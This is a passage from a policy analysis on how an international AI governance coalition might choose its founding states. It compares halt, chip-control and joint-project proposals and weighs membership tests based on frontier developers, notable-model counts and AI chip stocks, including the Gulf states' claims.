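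Founders would have some protection outside the voting. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

MacAskill took the voting scheme from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States founded in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States preferred a small group because fewer members could agree faster. Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which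 raised the American figure. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed votes from other members, usually another 12.5 percent.

In return, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. Under the AGI plan, members would similarly promise to replace the first treaty within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Waiting would be riskier for the smaller founders than it was with satellites, because once AGI exists, the United States may need Dutch machines or Japanese materials less and so have less reason to give up votes.

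The plan describes its founding group as "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population. MacAskill defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision. In the annotated version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill reports growing more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project without the United States or China. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not David Abecassis, who co-wrote the superintelligence treaty.) The paper argues that countries which rely on American or Chinese models risk losing access, exposing their data and accepting worse terms of trade, while countries that avoid those models may fall behind economically and militarily. A shared project would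 give its members frontier models of their own.

The members would be "AI bridge powers", which Abecassis and colleagues define as countries that have significant capabilities for developing AI, such as skilled researchers, data and computing infrastructure, but lack the scale to sustain frontier development independently. "Frontier AI states" can build, deploy and keep improving frontier models by themselves, so a country that gained this ability would no longer be a bridge power. The definition therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on capability but gives no number for either.

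The proposal recommends that appointed managers make decisions quickly, supervised by the member states, which could contribute money, computing infrastructure, data or staff. It does not name the founders or allocate votes. Part of the case for feasibility is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who now work in American laboratories and would have to move.

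The United States could still defeat this project from outside by blocking sales of advanced hardware. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members will keep buying this hardware, much of it from American companies. The partnership therefore needs the United States as a supplier, even though it does not need it to join.

Others doubt that middle powers should try to reach the frontier at all. A Forethought essay advises against it because catching up with the United States would be very hard. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that they can gain more influence by combining their different strengths in partnerships than by pursuing independence. If so, the best founders would be states with something to trade, such as chipmaking machinery or memory chips, and a country's ability to train models would matter less.

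### Starting a halt without the leading states

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, want middle powers to start a halt themselves. Their treaty would take effect once its members represented at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. No particular state would have to sign. The organisations chose thresholds they considered high enough to put pressure on the superpowers but low enough to reach without a superpower's support. Until the treaty took effect, members would not have to confront anyone or bear the largest costs.

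Once the treaty took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and limit imports of AI services from non-members. If a state continued dangerous research, they would impose penalties that rose from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would set the response to each violation in advance, and all members would act together, so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation. As membership grew, the United States and China would each have a reason to join, because joining would help isolate the other.

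Neither economic output nor population measures a country's control over the chip supply. The treaty could take effect without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and its members would then have little advanced hardware to withhold. They would have to apply pressure mainly by restricting access to their own markets.

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the proposal honest about how much such a strategy would demand, but sees no prospect of governments accepting it. He argues that it offers members no way to back out and that each could gain a great deal by defecting. He accepts that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have leverage, but says using it would be "economically suicidal". The Forethought essay on middle powers is more hopeful, because the United States needs its allies' help to compete with China. But the allies'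 most powerful threat would be to sell chips and equipment to China instead, which the essay admits is far outside current political debate. In both accounts, the leverage lies with a few chip-supplying states, so a treaty that relies on pressure would be stronger if it required some of them to sign before it took effect.

### Purpose and political judgement

| Design | Purpose | Founders | Decisions | China's place |
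|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence halt | Stop progress towards superintelligence | United States and China lead | Both must agree; each has a veto | Leads with the United States |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from states without approved safeguards | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Members' export decisions | Outside; could regain access by complying |
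| Joint AGI project | Build AGI without giving one country control | Five Eyes, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | United States holds 52%; major decisions need two-thirds | Invited to join later |
| Bridge-power partnership | Build frontier AI independently of the United States and China | States that fit the definition | Left to the founders | Outside |
| Middle-power treaty | Stop superintelligence through outside pressure | Any states with 20% of world output and population | Penalties set in advance | Under pressure to join, like the United States |

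The coalition's purpose explains the broad differences in proposed membership. A halt has to bind the states where developers train frontier models, while chip controls can begin with the states that supply the chips. States that form a project to stop depending on the United States and China have reason to leave both out.

But plans with the same purpose can still start with different states. The superintelligence halt and the middle-power treaty have the same aim, and Conjecture and ControlAI suggest pairing their treaty with the verification rules that MIRI's researchers drafted. Both plans fail unless the United States and China eventually comply. MIRI's researchers start with those two countries because they expect them to bring in the rest. Conjecture and ControlAI start with everyone else because they do not want to wait until a superpower is willing. The two groups differ in their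 forecasts of which governments will act first, and no measure of AI power can resolve that disagreement.

The treatment of Taiwan also reflects political judgement. Belfield counts it among the states the chip agreement needs, the AGI plan leaves it out of the founding group, and MIRI's researchers offer it a side arrangement. Taiwan's factories are equally important in all three cases. The 52 percent share for the United States is another concession to politics. MacAskill justifies it by American dominance and the need for Washington's agreement.

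One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to remove a state from the list and consider what the others could still do. Without New Zealand, the joint AGI project would lose a trusted intelligence partner but could still train its models. Without the Netherlands, the members could use the chips they already had but would struggle to expand production for the plan's training runs, which are perhaps three or ten times the size that companies would otherwise attempt. Without the United States, the project would lose more than half the planned investment and the companies most likely to do the work. Germany's place depends on whether chipmakers could replace what German firms supply.

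## States with frontier AI developers

Under the developer test, a state qualifies if it hosts a frontier developer. A coalition using this test would have to decide how close a developer's models must be to the best one, and what makes a developer belong to one state rather than another. Depending on the answers, the list could include only the United States, the United States and China, or those two and a few others.

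### Distance from the best model

Analysts often express the distance as a lag in time. If a model scores s on some index, its lag on date t is

t − t*(s)

where t*(s) is the first date on which a leading public model scored s or more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses this method to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

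Because Kimi is Chinese, 93 days is also an upper limit on China's lag by this index. A Chinese developer that keeps its parameters private may lag by less. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, and a public index cannot measure those.

A three-month limit would have the odd result of China, judged by Kimi alone, qualifying for a founding conference in November but not for one in the first week of December. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model appeared, and by 3 December it was two days over three months.

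The formula also works poorly for a coalition that wants to halt AI progress. If the members stop at a certain level and an outsider's model matches it a year later, the formula gives the outsider a lag of twelve months, even though nobody has a better model. A halt agreement would work better if it compared models' scores directly.

If a founding rule required a percentage of the leading model's score, the result would depend on how the index sets its scale. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's government originally asked its developers for about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Kimi had about 92 percent of Fable 5.2's score in December, so a founding rule set at 95 percent would have admitted only the United States, unless a closed Chinese model did better. A new scale could move China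 across that line without any change in its models.

The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the tests used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and is run by the American research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity skills alone, where the top open-weight model is also Chinese, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. A coalition formed to limit access to hacking tools would have reason to prefer the cybersecurity figure.

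The table uses the best open-weight models as a stand-in for China. The United States passes at every limit because its developers have the leading models.

| Measure | Lag | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index, 4 November (Raschka) | 64 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General index, 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities index, 2026 average (Epoch AI) | 4 months | No | Yes | Yes |
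| Cybersecurity skills (Barry) | 6–7 months | No | No | Yes |

These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Sha Sajadieh, who heads Stanford's AI Index, told ZDNet Korea that outsiders can hardly check whether test questions ended up in a model's training data (김, 2026, *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*). Developers can also tune a model to questions they have seen. A coalition would therefore want to keep its test secret, but a government that failed a secret test would have little reason to accept the result.

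Training compute is a less objective measure than it appears. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the details of several of their largest models. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, Epoch then estimates compute from the hardware used or from the model's design and data. Where it can do neither, it infers compute from benchmark scores, so those estimates are not independent of measured capability. Inspectors could obtain the actual figures only after an agreement gave them access.

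### The candidates for third place

South Korea has the best claim to come next. In August 2026, Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). Three other Korean models, all from the same state-backed project, scored 37, 35 and 31 (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026).

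Korea would still fail at three months. All four teams released their models openly, and Kimi, the leading open-weight model in December, was 93 days behind, so the Korean models were at least that far behind. It is harder to tell whether Korea would pass at six or twelve months, because a world ranking does not convert into months and Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in October that the project aimed to bring its models closer to the open-weight models in global use, which suggests a longer lag than China's. Korea might pass at twelve months, but confirming this would require scoring its models on a common scale.

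Despite Motif's result, the science ministry dropped it from the project because its model did less well on usefulness. The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users' experience. The three remaining teams, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, were each to get about 1,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs in the second half of the year, up from around 768 in the first half. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands. Korea's best evidence under a developer test therefore came from a company that the government had stopped supporting. The ministry sensibly wanted models that Korean businesses would use, but the prospect of a coalition seat would have given it a reason to keep Motif.

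France and the United Arab Emirates were further behind. If Motif 3 was the best model from any third country, no French or Emirati model scored higher on that index in August. A twelve-month limit could admit both countries or neither.

### What makes a developer belong to a state

A rule could tie a developer to the state where it has its headquarters, where its owners are, where it trains its models, or whose law it must obey. These criteria identify the same state for most developers, but not for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but was bought by Google, an American company, in 2014.

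The United Kingdom would count as an AI power if the test were where a leading developer has its headquarters, because DeepMind is based there, but it would probably fail a test of ownership, because Google owns DeepMind. Stanford HAI instead credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so several countries can count the same model. That rule could give the United Kingdom a share of DeepMind's work, but the published figures show little sign of it. The United Kingdom had one notable model in total in 2025, while Google, which includes DeepMind in Stanford HAI's count by organisation, had 14.

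Poleg avoids the double counting by dividing a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. This keeps the world total correct, but the shares do not indicate which government could stop a training run.

The developer test is meant to find governments that can give developers orders, so legal control is the most useful tie between a state and a developer. Britain can regulate DeepMind in London, inspect its offices and fine it, but Google could continue the same project with staff and computers elsewhere. An American order to the parent company would cover the whole business. By this measure, DeepMind counts mainly for the United States. Britain would have a stronger claim in a coalition that wanted to examine the laboratory's research or protect it from spies.

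The French government could regulate Mistral directly, but the evidence does not show that the company's models are near the frontier. Stanford HAI credits France with one notable model in 2025.

The Emirati case raises the question of what counts as training a model. A developer in Abu Dhabi or anywhere else can download a Chinese open-weight model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. If that counted, any state with a competent laboratory could qualify a few months after each Chinese release, so the rule would have to require the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. A criterion based on where models are trained would also help the Emirates, because it would credit them with models that American companies trained in Gulf data centres. That criterion would measure where the chips are, which the compute test is meant to measure.

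### How South Korea went from five models to eight

Some governments prefer a simpler figure, the number of notable models a country produces. Stanford HAI published its annual index on 13 April 2026. The original chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), credited the United States with 50 notable models released in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) quoted Bae as saying that the new government's support for AI was already producing results and that Korea could become one of the world's top three AI powers.

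Officials in Seoul thought Stanford's count of five Korean AI models was too low. The science ministry and the news site ZDNet Korea asked Stanford to check again, and on 23 April the ministry announced that the figure would rise to eight. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) lists four from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. Five of the eight came from the government's own project. According to DigitalToday (2026), the ministry described the missing models as omissions and treated the correction as global recognition of Korean performance.

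Stanford revised other countries' figures at the same time. Its original numbers came from the 12 February version of Epoch AI's database, and the revised ones came from the 22 April version.

| Country or area | Original count for 2025 | Revised count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Singapore | Not shown | 1 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each | 1 each |

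The world total rose by seven, from 95 to 102, while the figures in the table rose by a total of 18. Much of the increase probably came from assigning countries to models already in the database, or from counting new models for more than one country. Korea stayed third, far behind the first two. A membership rule that required six notable models would have excluded Korea under the first version and admitted it under the second, although the models Korea released in 2025 had not changed.

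A model can also be "notable" without coming near the frontier in overall performance. Epoch's staff choose notable models by hand, for reasons such as an advance on the state of the art, historical significance or many citations. In the revised count, LG AI Research has four notable models for 2025, as many as DeepSeek. Three of Korea's eight notable models have 32 billion parameters, while the largest reported models have about a trillion. Size alone is a poor guide to performance, and Stanford HAI mentions a small American model that matches a far larger one on several benchmarks. But Sajadieh also told 김 that Korea's models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks that the index follows.

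Sajadieh added that the index gives no overall national ranking and that a country's position depends on the indicator. Korea, for example, leads the world in AI patents per person. Korean officials have nevertheless treated the model count as a ranking of nations. In August the ministry announced that Epoch had listed all four of the project's latest models as notable. The law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) noted that only the United States, China and South Korea then had models from 2026 on the list. A week later a vice-minister said the project's progress had strengthened Korea's position as one of the three leading AI powers.

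South Korea had some reason to distrust Stanford's count of foundation models (large general-purpose models). The 2024 index credited the country with none, against 109 for the United States, 20 for China, eight for the United Kingdom and four for the United Arab Emirates. The government protested through its consulate in San Francisco and named several existing Korean models, including Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE. 장 (2026) reports in *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준* that in June 2026 the government opened an AI policy centre whose work includes gathering data on Korean models and supplying it to the compilers of foreign indexes.

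Nothing in this story suggests that the three extra models were added wrongly. But a government with the staff to look for omissions will find them, while a country without such staff may stay undercounted. If founding seats depended on the count, every candidate would send in corrections, as Poland did at the ILO. Governments could also pay for several modest models to raise their totals. Judging each state by its best model would remove that incentive, though developers would still have reason to tune the model to the test.

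### Whether the test finds the right states

The main argument for the developer test is that the states it selects can act directly. Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 45 of them. A government with authority over such a company can require a licence, send inspectors or order a training run to stop, without first tracing chips through several countries. It may also be the only government that can demand to see the company's unreleased models. This is why the proposed superintelligence treaty puts the United States and China in charge of its council.

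A government's direct control works best before a model's release, because the government cannot recall copies of the weights once the developer publishes them. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, so states with frontier developers soon lose control of some of the models those developers produce.

The test may also select too few states. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else, and a limit of three or six months could leave a coalition of two. Two members might be enough to start a halt, but the agreement would then depend on relations between Washington and Beijing. The limit could instead match the time the coalition needs to react. If it takes a year to bring a new state into the agreement, the members should care about any developer that could reach a forbidden level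 within a year. A state twelve months behind would then have a claim to join, although it could not build today's best model.

The test leaves out supplier states wherever the limit is set. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, and South Korea could fail the test even if its memory makers supplied the developers that passed.

The results can also change quickly. Among the open-weight models Raschka examined, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets with every cycle of releases. Averaging the lag over a year would stop a state from moving in and out of the leading group with each release, but it would also delay the recognition of newcomers.

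South Korea does not yet have a frontier AI developer, but it plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a new programme to build frontier models, starting in March 2027. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, has asked the government to specify the programme's goal and timeline, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". If the programme succeeds, South Korea could pass the developer test soon after a coalition has chosen its founding members without it.

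## States with large stocks of AI chips, and the case of the Gulf

Under the compute test, a state qualifies if it holds enough AI chips, so the founders would have to define what counts as holding a chip. The United States qualifies under any definition, and China under most. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came second in the world in one ranking for 2025, although its share of the chips now running is probably about 1 percent or less.

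### What a rule could count

A rule could count the chips on a state's territory, where the government can send inspectors, cut off the power or seize the machines. But the government may have no say in what the chips compute, because a company can build a data centre in one country and use it from another, as the researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same caution about its figures on large AI clusters, because customers abroad can rent many of these clusters through cloud services.

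Counting the chips that a state's companies own gives different results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies wherever the machines are, and counts rented capacity as the cloud company's. It assigns ownership informally because some data centres have joint owners or serve as security for loans. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so Epoch AI tracks developers' use in a separate dataset, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

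Location and ownership differ throughout the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain but find only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they find one position held by Vietnamese companies and four on Vietnamese territory. They add that neither company ownership nor location is enough to establish government control.

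Counting the chips each government can command would come closest to what a coalition needs, but several governments may have power over the same chips. Suppose an Emirati company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, an American developer rents it, and the chips arrived under an American export licence. The Emirati government can shut down the data centre. The American government can forbid the developer to train models there and refuse to license the next delivery of chips. Neither could easily start a training run without the developer's staff and software. Both governments therefore have the power to stop the chips being used, which is enough for a coalition that wants to halt training, but a joint project to build AI would need the power to use them.

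Announced but unbuilt capacity is the easiest to find because companies and governments publicise it, usually in megawatts or gigawatts of electricity. Whether the chips arrive depends on finance, construction and, in some countries, licences.

### The national figures

Epoch AI's database of chip imports, updated on 12 November 2026, has the newest estimates by territory. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where they go next, and adds the chips that China makes for itself. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

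The American share is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the United States took 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower models.

Ownership of AI chips is about as concentrated as their location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

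Abecassis and colleagues' proposal for a partnership of bridge powers contains older figures. It lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China, and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. These numbers are far too small to be national totals, since the world had about 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. They come from a dataset of known clusters, which covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. They are still useful for comparing countries' shares if the known clusters are typical of the rest.

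| Measure | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters (Abecassis and colleagues) | October 2025 | 75% | 15–16% | 9–10% |
| Chips owned by companies (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | At most 24%, including other American firms |
| Chips on territory (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| New chips on territory (何) | First half of 2026 | 78% | Part of the remainder | At most 22%, including China |

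A short calculation with the 2025 figures shows how few states could pass a threshold of 5 percent. If the American chips were 75 percent of the total, the total was

1,079,000 / 0.75 ≈ 1,439,000

and the rest of the G7 held 79,000 of that, or about 5.5 percent. Six countries shared it: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. For one of them to pass 5 percent, the other five would have had to make do with half a percent between them. Every country outside China and the G7 had to fit into the last 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 percent, so no Gulf state could have passed either.

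The import figures leave slightly more room for other states. If the United States has 72 percent and China 10, at most three others could have more than 5 percent each. None of these is likely to be European, because Europe as a whole has only about 5 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. That leaves about 13 percent for Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, Malaysia, the Gulf states and all others, so at most two of them could exceed 5 percent. A 5 percent threshold would therefore probably select only the United States and China, as a strict developer test would. The European Union might come close if the coalition let it join as a single member.

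The bar would already be high in absolute terms. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sixty or so largest AI data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, so a state would need 2.2 million to reach 5 percent and 440,000 to reach 1 percent.

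### Why China's share is hard to fix

China passes a 5 percent threshold on all these measures, though only just on some. Whether it would pass a 10 percent threshold depends on the measure. Europe 2031 calculates that China has about 5 percent of world compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. A threshold set in gigawatts would therefore favor states with less efficient chips.

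Smuggling adds more uncertainty. The ownership data exclude chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Chinese companies' recorded purchases came to about one million out of a world stock of 20 million, adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 6 and 13 percent. Under a 10 percent threshold, China might qualify only if its smuggled chips were counted, and Beijing would have to declare them to get its seat.

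Import records can also place chips in the wrong country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the difference as a sign of smuggling. Anyone who relied on the Malaysian records alone would count those servers as Malaysia's. Technical checks on where chips are could help. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes growing interest in these checks among American policymakers, who want to use them to catch smugglers. A coalition could use the same methods to count its members' chips.

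A territorial count also has to exclude chips that nobody is using. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stored in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's count. The same number of chips would put a smaller country above 1 percent. Counting only chips that are installed and running would avoid this problem but require more inspections.

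### The ranking that put the Emirates second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked countries by total AI computing power, using 746 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset. Its ranking is unlike any other estimate in this field.

| Country | Clusters | H100-equivalents | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 187 | 39.7 million | 19.8 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 23.1 million | 6.4 GW |
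| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 7.2 million | 2.4 GW |
| South Korea | 13 | 5.1 million | 3.0 GW |
| France | 18 | 2.4 million | 2.0 GW |
| India | 8 | 1.2 million | 1.1 GW |
| China | 230 | 0.4 million | 0.3 GW |

The Emirati figure cannot describe computing power that existed in 2025, because it is larger than the whole world's stock at the end of that year, which was about 17 million H100 equivalents by one estimate and 20 million by another. The ten countries in the full ranking total about 79 million. TRG Datacenters also lists 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to be as powerful as about 120 H100s.

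TRG Datacenters almost certainly counted planned clusters. Epoch AI's dataset includes them, since the Federal Reserve (2026) used it to chart expansion planned up to 2030. The Emirates could also hardly have reached 6.4 gigawatts without the five-gigawatt campus that Abu Dhabi had only just announced. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, counted only the 482 existing clusters in Epoch AI's data and gave the United States 77.6 percent of the computing power and China 10.8 percent.

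China also ranked low because the data on it were incomplete. The data covered only verified systems, so Federal Reserve staff treated them as a lower bound, and they left China out of the chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The ranking therefore compared Emirati building plans with only the confirmed part of China's existing stock. Better Chinese data alone would not have corrected the order. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates, one from chip supply and one from demand, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. With that figure, China would have risen only to fifth, behind South Korea.

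If founding seats depended on a count like this one, a government could win a seat by announcing a very large data centre. Even if the government meant to build it on time, it might not, since projects of this size often fall behind schedule.

### What the Gulf states have and what they plan

The UAE announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42, an Emirati company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned campus, were still only "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

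Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its government-backed AI company, Humain, plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes a smaller project with Nvidia, of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts. It was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

American approvals have been much smaller than the Gulf's plans. On 19 November 2025, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and Humain. Even if each company could buy that many, and each chip was equivalent to two and a half H100s, the total would be 175,000 H100-equivalents, split between two countries. That would be about 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and 0.4 percent of the stock in July 2026.

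Completing the five-gigawatt campus would add less to the Gulf's share of world AI capacity than its size suggests, because other countries are also building data centres. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and expects about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Five gigawatts is a sixth of the 2026 total but would be only 1.4 percent of the 2031 total.

But a national share can understate the importance of one very large site. Frontier training needs many chips in one place, and the finished campus would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. A coalition concerned with training runs could measure each state's largest cluster instead of its total stock. The Emirates might then qualify once Stargate UAE was complete, even if a country with more chips spread over many small data centres did not.

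Qatar has a weaker claim than either neighbour under any version of the test. Europe 2031 lists six countries outside the United States, China and Europe with announced projects of a gigawatt or more, and Qatar is not among them. Qatar has mostly been an investor in AI.

### The terms of the American licences

In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its rules for the Emirates, partly in return for Emirati support against Iran. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies would no longer need licences for AI chips. However, the department still has to approve each recipient by name, according to lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026).

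The text of the rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sorts buyers in the Emirates as follows:

| Buyer | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
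| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed; the department intends to look on applications favourably |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other firms | Licence or individual approval needed |

The department moved the Emirates into its most favoured group of countries, whose members normally do not need licences for AI chips, but then added a clause that kept the requirement for the Emirates. Other companies can ask for approval, and American officials must decide within thirty days, based on American security and foreign policy interests.

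The date in the third row matters most for a founding coalition. G42 and Core42 automatically lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. Under the rule, they are expected to become American companies by then or apply again. If G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, does become American, a count by ownership would credit its chips to the United States instead of the Emirates, even though the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi.

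Under the exemption for government agencies, the rule sets no limit on how many chips the Emirati government may buy, though it keeps the American restrictions on particular uses and users. Chips that an Emirati ministry owns and runs on its own soil would count for the Emirates by location, ownership and command. A large government cluster would therefore be the most direct way for the Emirates to pass a compute test in their own right.

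The July change did not apply to Saudi Arabia. American policy towards the region has so far consisted of separate deals, and *U.S. AI Statecraft*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends replacing them with a general framework.

### Money and shareholdings

The Gulf states' wealth is more visible in their investment than in their chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that the Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed government-backed investment in national AI projects. Such projects rarely make a country independent, since more than three-fifths of those in the paper's index have a declared foreign partner, and four-fifths of these involve an American company.

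Gulf funds have also bought shares in the leading developers. MGX joined OpenAI's funding round of October 2024. That December, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in xAI, which SpaceX later bought. The Qatari fund also joined Anthropic's round of September 2025. These were minority investments alongside those of many other investors, so they gave the funds no power to order or stop a training run.

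Some of the money also goes toward data centres in the United States, which already has over 70 percent of all AI compute. The Emirates have promised to match their investment in AI at home with investment in American data centres, and they reaffirmed this when Washington eased its export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

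### Should a Gulf state be a founder?

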